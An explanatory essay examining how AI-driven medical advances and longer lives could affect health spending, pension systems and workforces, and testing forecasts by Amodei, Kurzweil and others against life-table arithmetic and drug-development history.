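How a country pays for health care affects which effect is larger. If insurers pay doctors for every scan and visit, doctors can use the time that AI saves for more scans and visits. If a government sets a fixed budget, the time saved is more likely to shorten waiting lists, and spending will rise only if voters ask for more. Breyer and Lorenz suggest that fixed budgets are one reason studies of whole countries often find no link between ageing and health spending.

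Long-term care could become more expensive even if AI makes most medicine cheaper. Suppose AI makes other industries more productive and wages there rise by 20%, while care homes still need as many staff as before. The homes would have to raise wages by a similar amount to keep their staff. If wages are two-thirds of a home's costs, a place would cost about 13% more. Workers whose pay had risen by 20% could afford that through higher taxes or fees, but retired people on fixed incomes could not.

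## Can pensions and workforces carry people who live longer?

Suppose everyone in a country works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85. That gives 45 years of work and 20 of retirement, or 2.25 years of work for each year of retirement. If births stay constant, the country also has 2.25 workers for each retired person. In most public pension systems, today's workers pay for today's pensions. If a pension is half the average wage, workers must contribute 22% of their wages.

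If a new treatment let everyone live to 95 and people still retired at 65, they would have only 1.5 working years for each retired year, so the pension system would have to change.

| Response to ten extra years of life | Retirement age | Contribution, as a share of wages | Pension, as a share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the treatment | 65 | 22% | 50% |
| Raise contributions | 65 | 33% | 50% |
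| Cut pensions | 65 | 22% | 33% |
| Retire later | 72 | 22% | 50% |

Retirement at 72 keeps the ratio at 2.25. People then work for about seven of their ten added years and still have three more years of retirement than before. Governments could also combine smaller changes of each kind.

Covering the cost by raising contributions alone would be painful but possible. Workers' take-home pay would fall from 78% of their wages to 67%, a loss of 14%. About ten years of wage growth at 1.5% a year would offset that loss. Even if the treatment arrived overnight, the cost would build up over ten years, because an 85-year-old needs ten years to reach 95. Take-home pay would therefore stay roughly flat for a decade and then start rising again.

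### Longer lives or fewer births?

A country can run short of workers without anyone living longer. This table gives the number of workers per retiree in the same example, where people retire at 65 and generations are 30 years apart.

| | Births stay constant | Each generation is a quarter smaller than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies at 85 | 2.25 | 1.66 |
| Everyone dies at 95 | 1.50 | 1.05 |

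Low fertility strains pensions and workforces almost as much as ten extra years of life, and the strain is harder to relieve. People who live longer can work longer and still have a longer retirement. But if births fall and life expectancy stays at 85, people have to work until 69 to keep 2.25 workers per retired person, which shortens retirement from 20 years to 16.

Most of the ageing that governments now face comes from low fertility. In the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report*, Oppers, Chikada and colleagues (2012) attribute two-thirds of the expected cost of ageing between 2010 and 2050 to fewer births and one-third to longer life after retirement. Acemoglu notes that about two-thirds of humanity now lives in countries with below-replacement fertility. He expects the old-age dependency ratio to rise by 2035 from 39 to 50 in Italy and from 21 to almost 34 in China.

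Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, model a world economy in which retirement ages stay fixed and pensions keep pace with incomes. In their model, the average payroll tax for old-age benefits rises from 13.1% in 2017 to 25.4% in 2100. Chinese workers pay 38.1% in 2100 under the UN's 2024 population forecast, compared with 28.1% under its 2017 forecast, which expected more births.

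Taxes on that scale would be a heavy burden, but workers in the model also become much richer. Output per worker grows by 2.1% a year, so it is 5.6 times as high in 2100 as in 2017. The average tax on all income rises from 31.4% to 40.8%. If pay kept up with output, a typical worker would still have nearly five times as much after tax as in 2017.

### When people live longer than planners expected

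Pension funds can prepare for longer lives if they anticipate them. Longevity risk is the danger that people will live longer than planners expected. In Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States, 20-year forecasts of life expectancy made in recent decades were too low by three years on average, according to Oppers and colleagues. The forecasters had wrongly assumed that progress would slow down.

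Oppers and colleagues estimated the extra cost if people again live three years longer than forecast and everyone aged 65 and over receives 60% to 80% of their former income. In 2050, the extra cost would be 1.5% to 2% of national income in advanced economies and 1% to 1.3% in emerging ones. From 2010 to 2050, it would total about 50% of one year's national income in advanced economies and 25% in emerging ones.

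The cumulative figures sound alarming because they add up 40 years of spending. The yearly cost is about equal to one year's growth in a rich economy. It is also calculated as if nobody worked past 65, and Oppers and colleagues themselves recommend linking retirement ages to life expectancy.

Company pension funds have less room to adjust, because they have promised fixed payments for life. If their members lived three years longer, American company funds would owe about 9% more. Many of these funds made the problem worse by using old data, and some still relied on a 1983 table of death rates almost 25 years later.

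The largest American pension programme, Social Security, already has a shortfall. Tables that the Social Security Administration published in 2026 show the programme's reserves running out in 2034. Its income that year would still cover about 83% of promised benefits. Over 75 years, the shortfall equals 4.42% of taxable wages, according to CRFB's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026). Workers and employers together currently pay 12.4% of those wages.

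Each year the programme's trustees also test what would happen if death rates fell faster than they expect. In recent reports, a fall of roughly 1.2% a year instead of 0.7% has increased the shortfall by about half a percentage point of taxable wages, which is noticeable but a small part of the total. For comparison, lower expected birth rates added 0.35 points in 2026 alone, mainly because the trustees cut their long-run fertility assumption from 1.9 children per woman to 1.75.

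### What slowed ageing would do to the American budget

In 2013, the economist Dana Goldman and colleagues studied a larger medical advance. They used the Future Elderly Model, which simulates the later lives of a sample of Americans over 50 and estimates each person's chances of falling ill, becoming disabled or dying. In one scenario, new cases of cancer fall by a quarter by 2030, and in another, heart disease falls by the same amount. In the delayed ageing scenario, the risks of death, disability and the main chronic diseases rise more slowly after 50.

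Delayed ageing would add 2.2 years, most of them healthy, to the life expectancy of a 51-year-old, while progress against cancer or heart disease would add only about one year. Delayed ageing would also make the population aged 65 and over about 7% larger in 2060, compared with at most 2% for progress against either disease alone.

In Goldman and colleagues' simulation, delayed ageing added 2.2 years of life but greatly increased government spending, especially on Social Security. Healthier people needed less care in any given year, but there were more of them, and Social Security pays pensions regardless of health. Gradually raising the age for Medicare from 65 to 68 and the age for a full Social Security pension from 67 to 68 was enough to offset the extra spending.

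Goldman and colleagues estimated the economic value of delayed ageing at $7.1 trillion over 50 years. The treatment was hypothetical, so this is not a forecast, but the study shows that the same advance can be very valuable and still worsen a government's budget.

### Why a budget cost is not the same as a loss

Investors who had bought life insurance policies from people dying of AIDS, a practice Oppers and colleagues describe, lost money when effective HIV drugs arrived in the mid-1990s. In Virginia, investors had to pay a patient with less than six months to live at least 80% of the policy's value in cash, and they collected the full amount when the patient died. Because the drugs kept patients alive, investors had to keep paying premiums and wait far longer for their money, but their losses were tiny compared with what the patients gained.

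A pension moves money from taxpayers to a retired person. Suppose an extra year of life for a retired American costs taxpayers $40,000 in pension and health care. Higher taxes also discourage some work, but even if that wasted another 50 cents for every dollar raised, the full cost would be $60,000. That is well below the $100,000 or more at which health economists often value a healthy year of life.

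A rise in death rates can look like good news if we consider only the budget, though few people would want to cut costs that way. Moneywise notes that the Social Security trustees assumed higher death rates in 2026 than before, which lowers the programme's long-term costs because people collect benefits for fewer years.

The budget problem still matters because a government cannot tax the value people place on being alive, so it has to find the $40,000 elsewhere. Raising the pension age saves the government money even if nobody works longer, since people can live on savings or depend on relatives for a few more years. But that only moves the cost from taxpayers to older people and their families. The country as a whole has more resources only if people work for some of the added years.

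### Would cures rescue Social Security and Medicare?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI will defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan to 150. He thinks this would leave Social Security and Medicare in a "radically improved" position, because the ratio of working-age to retired people would change drastically. In a note, he says he has heard that even half a percentage point of extra annual productivity growth would transform the outlook for these programmes.

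Whether the ratio improves depends on when people retire. If they work from 20 to 65 and live to 150, they have 45 years of work and 85 of retirement. Once people were living that long, a pension of half the average wage would take 94% of workers' pay, which no country could afford. To keep 2.25 working years for each retired year, people would have to retire at 110. They would have to retire even later for the ratio to improve, as Amodei expects.

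His claim therefore assumes that medicine will keep people fit enough to work past 100 and that they will actually work that long. Slowing ageing might make the first assumption true, but curing single diseases would not, because a 90-year-old cured of cancer would still have the other effects of ageing.

The claim about Medicare is easier to defend, since cheaper and more effective care could save money even if nobody worked longer. In *The Fiscal Frontier*, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2025) simulated how AI might affect American spending on old people over 20 years, assuming that tax revenue from work would not change. They started from an official forecast in which death rates fall by 0.74% a year.

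| What AI does | Yearly fall in death rates | Change in yearly growth of care used per person | Change in yearly growth of prices | Effect on the 2044 deficit, as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthens lives only | 2% | None | None | +0.9% |
| Also makes care a little more efficient | 2% | −0.5 points | −0.5 points | −0.3% |
| Lengthens lives more and reduces the need for care | 3% | −1 point | −1 point | −0.8% |
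| Lengthens lives more but people use more care | 3% | +1 point | −1 point | +1.6% |

In Harris and colleagues' most favourable case, the United States has over nine million more people aged 65 and over in 2044 than in the official forecast, yet its annual deficit is smaller, though only by about a ninth. The deficit shrinks because Medicare spends roughly 30% less on each older person than it otherwise would. Harris and colleagues call their assumptions about health care prices and use highly speculative, and they do not know whether AI will raise or lower either one.

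Productivity growth helps Social Security less than Amodei suggests. A worker's first pension payment depends on average wages, so faster wage growth also raises new pensions. But later payments rise only with prices. If wages grew 2% a year above inflation instead of 1%, a pension would be about 9% smaller relative to wages after ten years of retirement.

The trustees expect income to cover 78% of costs in 2050. A 9% saving would close about two-fifths of the gap, and closing all of it would take roughly three extra percentage points of growth a year. AI might raise growth that much, but the saving comes from letting pensions fall behind wages, which retired voters may not accept.

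### Can people work into their seventies?

The old-age dependency ratio counts everyone aged 65 or over as old, however long they have left to live. The demographers Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov proposed a different measure, in which old age begins when people have an average of 15 years left. According to Oppers and colleagues, a 63-year-old American could expect 15 more years in 1971 and 19 in 2007. By Sanderson and Scherbov's measure, the start of old age moved from 63 to the late sixties over that period.

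Their measure can fall as people live longer, even when the usual ratio rises. In the earlier example, when everyone dies at 85, old age starts at 70, and there are 30 old people for every 100 aged between 20 and 70. When everyone dies at 95, old age starts at 80, and there are 25 for every 100 aged between 20 and 80. The usual ratio, which always starts old age at 65, rises from 44 to 67.

The new measure reflects slowed ageing more realistically, but it could mislead if medicine kept frail people alive without making them stronger, because remaining years of life do not show how long a person could keep working. Pension laws are also still based on chronological age.

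Many people could probably work longer than they do. Courtney Coile, Kevin Milligan and David Wise compared American men in 2010 with men in 1977 who had the same risk of dying. If the men in 2010 had worked as much as the men in 1977, they would have worked about four more years between the ages of 55 and 69. This is a rough estimate, because some of them would have had worse health than the group's death rate suggests.

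Many people stop work before they can claim a pension. The OECD (2025) finds that employment drops rapidly from age 60, although more people over 55 work than two decades ago. Raising the pension age does little to help a 62-year-old who can't find work. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (2025) reports that automation has historically hurt older workers more than younger ones, and that older workers recover less easily from losing a job. AI could therefore shorten careers even as it helps people live longer.

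Raising the pension age also takes a larger share of retirement from people who die early. If it rises from 65 to 67, someone who dies at 75 loses a fifth of their retirement, while someone who dies at 95 loses a fifteenth. Poorer people tend to die younger and do more physical work, so a fair reform would need to let some of them retire earlier.

Voters often resist a higher pension age. In 2023, the French government raised the minimum age from 62 to 64 without a final vote in the National Assembly, despite protests by more than a million people. Parliament suspended the increase at the end of 2025. Resistance may grow as electorates age. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) warns that older voters and leaders are making reform harder (Butler, 2025). According to Allwork.Space, the bank finds that these groups prefer to protect pensions and restrict migration.

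Other countries have made later retirement almost routine. The Netherlands raises its pension age by eight months for each extra year of life expectancy, which is close to the earlier example's seven years in ten. Denmark also links its pension age to life expectancy, and that age will reach 70 in 2040.

But these reforms are slow. The United States passed a law in 1983 to raise its full pension age from 65 to 67, and the change will not be complete until 2027. If AI added several years to life expectancy within a decade, a country with a rule like the Dutch one could respond, but a country that needed a new political agreement each time it raised the pension age would probably fall behind.

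### Can machines replace the missing workers?

If people do not work longer, machines might do more of the work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries with faster-ageing workforces adopted more industrial robots, because middle-aged production workers were becoming scarce. A newer paper, which the blog Noahpinion quotes and attributes to Acemoglu, finds that places with lower birth rates produce more patents for labour-saving technology. According to the blog, this result is plausible but fits poorly with Acemoglu's earlier finding that robots reduced wages.

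Shortages of workers can therefore encourage automation, but it may not happen in the industries where older societies need it. Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that AI and robots most easily replace people in industries with young workforces, such as finance. Agriculture and health care employ many people and have older workforces, but less of their work can be automated. An OECD paper, *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, similarly finds that workers' exposure to automation declines rapidly with age.

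If software replaces a 25-year-old bank clerk while a hospital loses a 64-year-old nurse, the country gains a worker only if the clerk retrains or someone else takes the nurse's job. Higher nursing wages could attract young people but would make care more expensive. This is one reason to treat general forecasts with caution. The IMF thinks AI could help offset Asia's shrinking workforce if countries adopt it evenly, according to AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026). The EBRD expects the shrinking workforce in emerging Europe to slow growth in income per person by almost 0.4 percentage points a year until 2050, and Butler reports that the EBRD thinks AI alone cannot make up for this.

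AI has advanced quickly since the EBRD published that view in 2025, and robots may eventually do much of the physical work too. But most pension systems collect their money from wages, and automation can shift income from workers to the owners of machines. In the fastest AI scenario that Benzell and colleagues model, the share of American income that goes to capital rises from 34% in 2017 to 60% in 2050.

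If pensions cost 10% of national income, a payroll tax to fund them would take 15% of wages when workers receive 66% of all income, but 25% when they receive 40%. The country would be richer and better able to support its old people, but a pension system that taxed only wages could run short of money. Governments would have to tax profits or spending as well.

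## How far and how fast could AI-driven medicine lower death rates?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the best-known forecast of AI's effect on health, Amodei predicts that medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can direct experiments and can run as millions of copies. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026 but could take much longer.

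Amodei argues that a few major discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that small numbers of gifted researchers make them, often years later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that it could make them 100 times as fast, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments can't start until others have produced results.

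He expects this progress to make nearly all infections preventable or treatable, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to 150 years. He also writes that the list will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

### What the forecasters said in 2026

In August, Dario Amodei admitted that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises" (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). He added that most people think it is deceptive to say AI will cure cancer, and that a cure would persuade them.

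In September, Anthropic's CEO predicted cures for most diseases within five to ten years. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude had just found what may be a new mechanism for editing genes. The forecast depends on researchers being able to use AI at every stage of developing a treatment, according to *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (界面新闻, 2026).

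In a November video for investors, Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness. In his earlier, more cautious essay, Amodei expected doctors to prevent Alzheimer's but thought existing damage might be very hard to reverse, and he predicted only better treatment for heart disease. Anthropic was selling shares when he made the bolder claim, which is a reason to prefer the essay as a guide to his reasoning.

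Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, wants to end all disease with AI, according to WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026). His dated forecasts are about AI itself rather than disease. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in October he expected AI with all the abilities of the human mind in two to three years, down from the three to five he had predicted earlier in the year. He has also predicted a century of change in a decade.

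*‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2032, when it would give people at least one more year of healthy life for every year that passes. People would still die in accidents, of violence and of some infections. 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* quotes him giving an earlier date, 2029, and saying that research already gives back about four months for each year lived.

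According to the same article, the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky replied in November by calling escape velocity "voodoo demography". In 2024, Olshansky and his colleagues studied death rates in Hong Kong, the United States and eight countries whose people live especially long. They found that gains in life expectancy had mostly slowed between 1990 and 2019, and concluded that radically longer lives are unlikely this century unless scientists greatly slow ageing. Olshansky supports research to slow ageing. He and Amodei agree that very long lives require slower ageing but disagree about how soon anyone will achieve it.

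### Is a doubled lifespan "on trend"?

Amodei defends the prediction of a life expectancy of 150 by noting that it rose from about 40 years to 75 in the twentieth century. He argues that if AI produces another century of progress in a decade, a second doubling would be "on trend".

But the first doubling added 35 years, and the second would have to add 75. Life expectancy has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade, not by a constant percentage. Another century at the record pace of three months a year would raise the average from 75 to 100. Even a repeat of the full 35-year gain would raise it only to 110.

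The earlier gains also came largely from saving the young, as American life tables show.

| United States | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 47 | 77 |
| Share of newborns who would reach 65 | 41% | 82% |
| Further years expected at 65 | 12 | 18 |

Life expectancy at birth rose by 30 years over the century, while life expectancy at 65 rose by only six. The gains from preventing child deaths cannot be repeated. Americans who reach 65 now live another 19.5 years on average, so if nobody died before that age, life expectancy at birth would be 84.5, about six years more than in 2023.

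"Lifespan" can mean either average life expectancy or the greatest age that people reach. Average life expectancy nearly doubled, but the greatest age rose far less. The longest confirmed life is still that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. Amodei is therefore predicting that the average person will live almost 30 years longer than she did.

Amodei accepts that slowing ageing will take different treatments from those that stopped children dying of infections. He still expects life expectancy to keep rising because, he argues, smooth trends in complicated things are usually the sum of many different advances. History gives this some support, since life expectancy kept rising after the main gains shifted from children to older people, and it rose faster than official forecasters expected.

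Olshansky's figures are less discouraging than his conclusion might suggest. Life expectancy in the eight long-lived countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, or 2.7 months a year, which is only a little below the old record pace. But if the trend continued at this pace, life expectancy would reach 100 or 110, and reaching 150 would require a sharp break from it.

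Amodei also mentions drugs that increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. If they worked as well in people, an average lifespan of 80 years would rise to between 100 and 120. But treatments that greatly lengthen the lives of short-lived animals may do less for humans, who already live unusually long for mammals of their size.

### How much lower would death rates have to be?

An adult's risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age, so it doubles in a little over seven years. If a treatment halves the risk at every age, a 70-year-old will face the risk that a 63-year-old faces now, and people will live about seven years longer. For any other reduction, the gain is:

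added years = ln(k) / ln(1.1)

Here k is the number by which the treatment divides the risk, so k is 2 if the risk halves.

| Fall in the risk of death at every adult age | Years added to life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 75% | 15 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 48 |
| 99.9% | 72 |

Adding about 70 years of life therefore requires a roughly thousandfold reduction in death rates. An 80-year-old American now has about a 5% chance of dying within a year. A thousandfold reduction would lower that to one in 20,000, about half the risk for a ten-year-old today. Curing diseases one after another is unlikely to reduce death rates that much.

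Slower ageing could also raise the average lifespan to about 150 years. The risk of death would have to rise by 3% a year after age 30, instead of 10%, so that it doubled every 23 years. This means the body would have to age at around a third of its present speed from early adulthood. People who started treatment at 60 would gain less, because they would already have aged at the ordinary rate for 30 years.

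The same arithmetic can be used to test Kurzweil's forecast. In the American life table that 24 Канал cites, a 60-year-old man can expect 21.8 more years and a 61-year-old 21.0. For the 60-year-old to still have 21.8 years ahead of him at his next birthday, medicine has to add about nine months to his life expectancy. That requires death rates at his age and above to fall by about 9% that year, enough to cancel the 10% rise that comes with being a year older. They must then fall by another 9% every year after that.

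The official American forecast is that death rates will fall by 0.74% a year. For Kurzweil's prediction to be right, they would have to start falling about 12 times as fast by 2029 or 2032. His claim that life expectancy already rises by four months a year is too high for people who are already old. An American aged 65 could expect 17.2 more years in 1990 and 19.6 in 2019, a gain of one month per year.

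### What would cures for cancer and heart disease add?

Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths, and the people it kills would otherwise have lived roughly 15 more years on average. A cure would therefore add about 0.2 × 15 = 3 years to life expectancy. Heart disease causes 22% of deaths, but the people it kills are older and would otherwise have lived about 12 more years, so a cure would add about 0.22 × 12 = 2.6 years. In 1990, Olshansky, Bruce Carnes and Christine Cassel calculated the gains in more detail using death rates from 1985, and got about three years for cancer and slightly more for coronary heart disease.

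Curing several diseases in quick succession could lengthen lives by more than the sum of what each cure would add on its own. Suppose four diseases each cause a quarter of deaths at every age. By the formula above, curing one adds three years, curing two adds seven, and curing three adds about 15. Each cure adds more than the one before because fewer other diseases are left to kill the survivors.

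The calculation also assumes that people spared one disease are as healthy as everyone else, but the same people often have several diseases. Smoking, obesity and diabetes cause both heart disease and cancer, so someone a new drug saves from a heart attack has a higher than average risk of dying of something else.

The same calculation applies to Amodei's forecast for investors. Heart disease, cancer and Alzheimer's, together with suicides and drug overdoses as a rough measure of mental illness, accounted for just over half of American deaths in 2023. Without these deaths, the risk of dying would halve and life expectancy would rise by seven or eight years, or somewhat more because suicide and overdoses kill many young people. Americans would then live slightly longer than the Japanese do now. That would be a large gain for one decade, but only about a tenth of the gain he predicts from slower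 ageing.

Ashwin and colleagues estimated that eliminating all ageing-related diseases would add 17.4 years of life. For the world as a whole, this is the most useful upper limit on the gain from curing diseases without slowing ageing itself.

### How quickly did sulfa drugs lower death rates?

The sulfa drugs that reached American patients in 1937 are a good test of how fast new medicines can lower death rates, because doctors had no effective treatment for several of the infections these drugs cured. In a 2010 paper, the economists Seema Jayachandran, Adriana Lleras-Muney and Kimberly Smith measured the drugs' effect by comparing deaths from diseases they could treat with deaths from diseases they could not, before and after 1937. General improvements in living standards would affect both groups, so the comparison helps separate the effect of the drugs from those improvements.

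| Deaths in the United States, 1937–43 | Fall due to sulfa drugs |
|---|---|
| Scarlet fever | 52–65% |
| Women in pregnancy and childbirth | 24–36% |
| Pneumonia | 17–32% |
| All causes | 2–3% |

Although some of these changes are huge for six years, the drugs lowered total deaths by only 2% to 3%. They raised life expectancy by 0.4 to 0.7 years, an eighth to a fifth of the whole rise in that period. A drug can greatly reduce deaths from one disease but barely change the overall death rate, because most people die of something else.

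A 2% to 3% fall in death rates would also add less to life expectancy today than it did with sulfa drugs, which saved many children and young mothers with decades ahead of them. A cut of that size at every adult age would now add only 0.2 to 0.3 years. If AI led to ten such advances at once, death rates would fall by 20% to 30% and life expectancy would rise by two to four years.

Sulfa drugs spread quickly partly because American law did not yet require a maker to show that a drug was safe. In the autumn of 1937, one company's liquid version, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to show evidence of safety before selling a drug. Some of the delay that new medicines face today is meant to prevent similar deaths.

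### From discovery to wide use

Other treatments took much longer, and for different reasons.

| Treatment | Key discovery | First effective use in patients | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1928 | Early 1940s | American pharmacies, 1945 |
| Measles vaccine | Virus isolated, 1954 | Licensed in the United States, 1963 | Most of the world's infants by 1990 |
| Oral rehydration for diarrhoea | Sugar helps the gut absorb salt, 1960 | 1968 | Still under half of children with diarrhoea |
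| HIV drugs | Virus identified, 1983 | Effective combinations, 1996 | About half of people with HIV by 2017 |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Genome published, January 2020 | First approvals, December 2020 | More than half the world's people by the end of 2021 |

Unsolved scientific problems caused most of the delay in getting penicillin to patients. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but he could not purify the substance responsible, and a team at Oxford did not show that it cured infected mice until 1940. The war then led the American and British governments to pay for mass production, and civilians could buy the drug in 1945. More and better researchers could have greatly shortened the first 12 years, which supports Amodei's view that many discoveries could be made sooner.

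Oral rehydration needs almost no technology. Patients drink a mixture of sugar, salts and clean water that replaces the fluid lost in diarrhoea. In a refugee camp in 1971, it cut the share of cholera patients who died from about 30% to under 4%. More than 50 years later, most children with diarrhoea still do not get it. Health workers have to reach them, parents have to trust a cheap powder, and shops often earn more by selling other medicines.

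HIV drugs lowered death rates quickly in the United States but slowly in Africa. American deaths from AIDS more than halved between 1995 and 1997, because hospitals, insurers and public programmes could start providing the new drug combinations at once. In Africa, treatment cost over $10,000 per patient a year in 2000, and few governments could pay. The drugs became widely used there only after cheap copies and foreign aid arrived, and by then millions more people had died.

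Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of getting its inventions to people. That is true of antibiotics and vaccines in rich countries, but much less true of pills that people must take for decades. Cheap and effective drugs for high blood pressure have existed since the late 1950s, yet the World Health Organization estimates that only about one in five adults with the condition has it under control. Better use of these drugs could prevent many heart attacks and strokes without any new discovery.

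### Where AI-designed drugs stand

Isomorphic Labs, the best-funded company in the field, had not yet treated a patient in late 2026. On November 17, it announced that it had raised $5 billion and that laboratory and animal tests of its cancer and immunology drugs were going well enough to prepare for human trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It planned to apply for its first trial by the end of the year, according to 澎湃新闻. The drug company Merck began a partnership with it a week after the announcement, WATTBA reports.

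Other companies are further ahead. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether patients live longer. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed using physical simulation and machine learning, succeeded in two large final-stage trials the same year, but it will hardly affect death rates because it treats a skin disease.

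In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues calculated how often AI-discovered drugs had passed each stage of clinical trials. In the first stage, which mainly tests safety, 80% to 90% succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In the second, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, close to the usual rate. Only ten drugs had finished that stage, so the rate could change. These early results suggest that AI had become good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, but not yet at choosing which biological process to target.

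Human trials take up most of the time needed to develop a drug. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, calculated that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first human trial to approval.

| Stage | Average length (years) |
|---|---|
| Phase 1, mainly safety | 2.3 |
| Phase 2, first tests of whether the drug works | 3.6 |
| Phase 3, large trials | 3.3 |
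| Review by the regulator | 1.3 |

Suppose finding a drug and testing it in animals takes another five years. If AI cut this to one year and changed nothing else, the total would fall by about a quarter, from 15.5 years to 11.5. Faster reviews would save less than a year. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a scheme to review some important drugs in one or two months instead of 10 to 12. Progress ten times as fast therefore requires much shorter trials, or many more of them at once.

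### Why the delays could shrink

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a small benefit. Sample-size calculations support this. If 20% of patients with a disease die within a year, researchers need about 6,000 patients in each half of a trial to show that a drug lowers this to 18%, but only about 200 to show that it lowers it to 10%. One or two hospital networks could recruit that many in months. His main example is the Covid-19 vaccines, which worked so well that companies had convincing results less than a year after starting work on them.

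AI could also reduce the number of drugs that fail in trials. BIO found that 7.9% of drugs that entered human trials won approval, so companies tested about 13 drugs for each one that succeeded. If better predictions doubled the success rate, the same patients, doctors and money would yield twice as many approved drugs. Amodei hopes that AI will lead to cell, animal or computer models that predict human results more accurately, which would let companies skip some trials.

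Anthropic's founders wrote to investors that AI can also cut the time for writing a trial report "from months to minutes", Constantin reports. Software can search medical records for suitable patients and detect side effects sooner.

Perhaps the best argument on this side is that a delay does not limit how much progress is eventually made. If AI produces ten times as many good drugs each year from 2028, and each spends ten years in trials, patients will see no difference until 2038, but from then on ten times as many new drugs will reach them each year. All the forecast progress would still arrive, only later, provided there are enough patients and doctors to run the trials.

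### Why they might not

Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that drug industry executives and medical experts object that AI cannot skip development, trials and approval. In an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America, Pfizer's Chris Boshoff says AI is spreading quietly through drug development, without an overnight revolution. Drug companies know the process best, but they have less reason than a new competitor to imagine it changing.

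Their objection is most convincing for prevention. A vaccine trial during an epidemic is quick because many volunteers are soon exposed to the virus. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to be tested on healthy people, most of whom would not have developed symptoms for many years. If only 1% of volunteers a year fall ill, a trial with 1,000 people in each group will see about ten cases in the untreated group in its first year, too few to prove even a very large benefit. Researchers can enlarge the trial, recruit people at high risk or measure a warning sign such as protein in the blood. The last method is fastest, but several drugs have improved a warning sign without helping patients.

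Treatments for ageing are even harder to test. Olshansky points out that proving a treatment adds 20 years of life means waiting for people to live those years. Amodei partly agrees, writing that drugs against ageing especially need faster ways of testing, such as reliable measures of how old a body is. He admits that scientists might double the lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he forecasts without yet knowing they had done so.

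Researchers could get strong evidence in well under 20 years, however. About 3% of 75-year-old Americans die within a year. If a treatment immediately halved that risk, a trial with 2,000 people of that age in each group would have about 60 deaths in the untreated group and 30 in the treated group within 12 months, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A drug that slowed ageing to a third of its normal speed would take longer to show an effect, because both groups would start with the same risk. After five years, the treated group's risk of dying would be about 28% lower. A large trial could detect that difference, but it could not show whether the benefit would last for decades.

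Gefen reports that in 2026 most anti-ageing research was still limited to cells, animals or small human studies, and much of it targeted particular diseases. Cures for single diseases are therefore likely to arrive before treatments that slow ageing as a whole.

### How large a fall in death rates is plausible?

The American death rate from heart disease fell about 2.2% a year between 1970 and 2019, the greatest success so far against a disease of old age. The next table shows how much life expectancy would rise if death rates from all causes fell at that pace or at others.

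| Yearly fall in death rates at every adult age | Years added after 10 years | Years added after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74% (official American forecast) | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2.2% (as fast as heart disease, 1970–2019) | 2 | 5 |
| 5% | 5 | 11 |
| 9% (Kurzweil's escape velocity) | 10 | 20 |

To achieve the decline in the second row, medicine would have to match its success against heart disease for every cause of death, including dementia, falls and cancers that have resisted treatment for decades. AI might achieve that or more, since it could work on all of them at once. The decline in the third row is more than twice as fast and has no precedent among the old in a rich country, but it would be possible if cures for several major diseases arrived together and nearly everyone got them.

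The starting date is as uncertain as the pace. A drug that enters human trials at the beginning of 2027 and takes the usual time will reach pharmacies in mid-2037. If AI and regulators halve that time, it will arrive in the spring of 2032. Large effects on national death rates would follow a few years after that in rich countries, and later where patients cannot afford the drugs or have no clinic nearby.

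## What would cures or slower ageing do to population in a low-fertility world?

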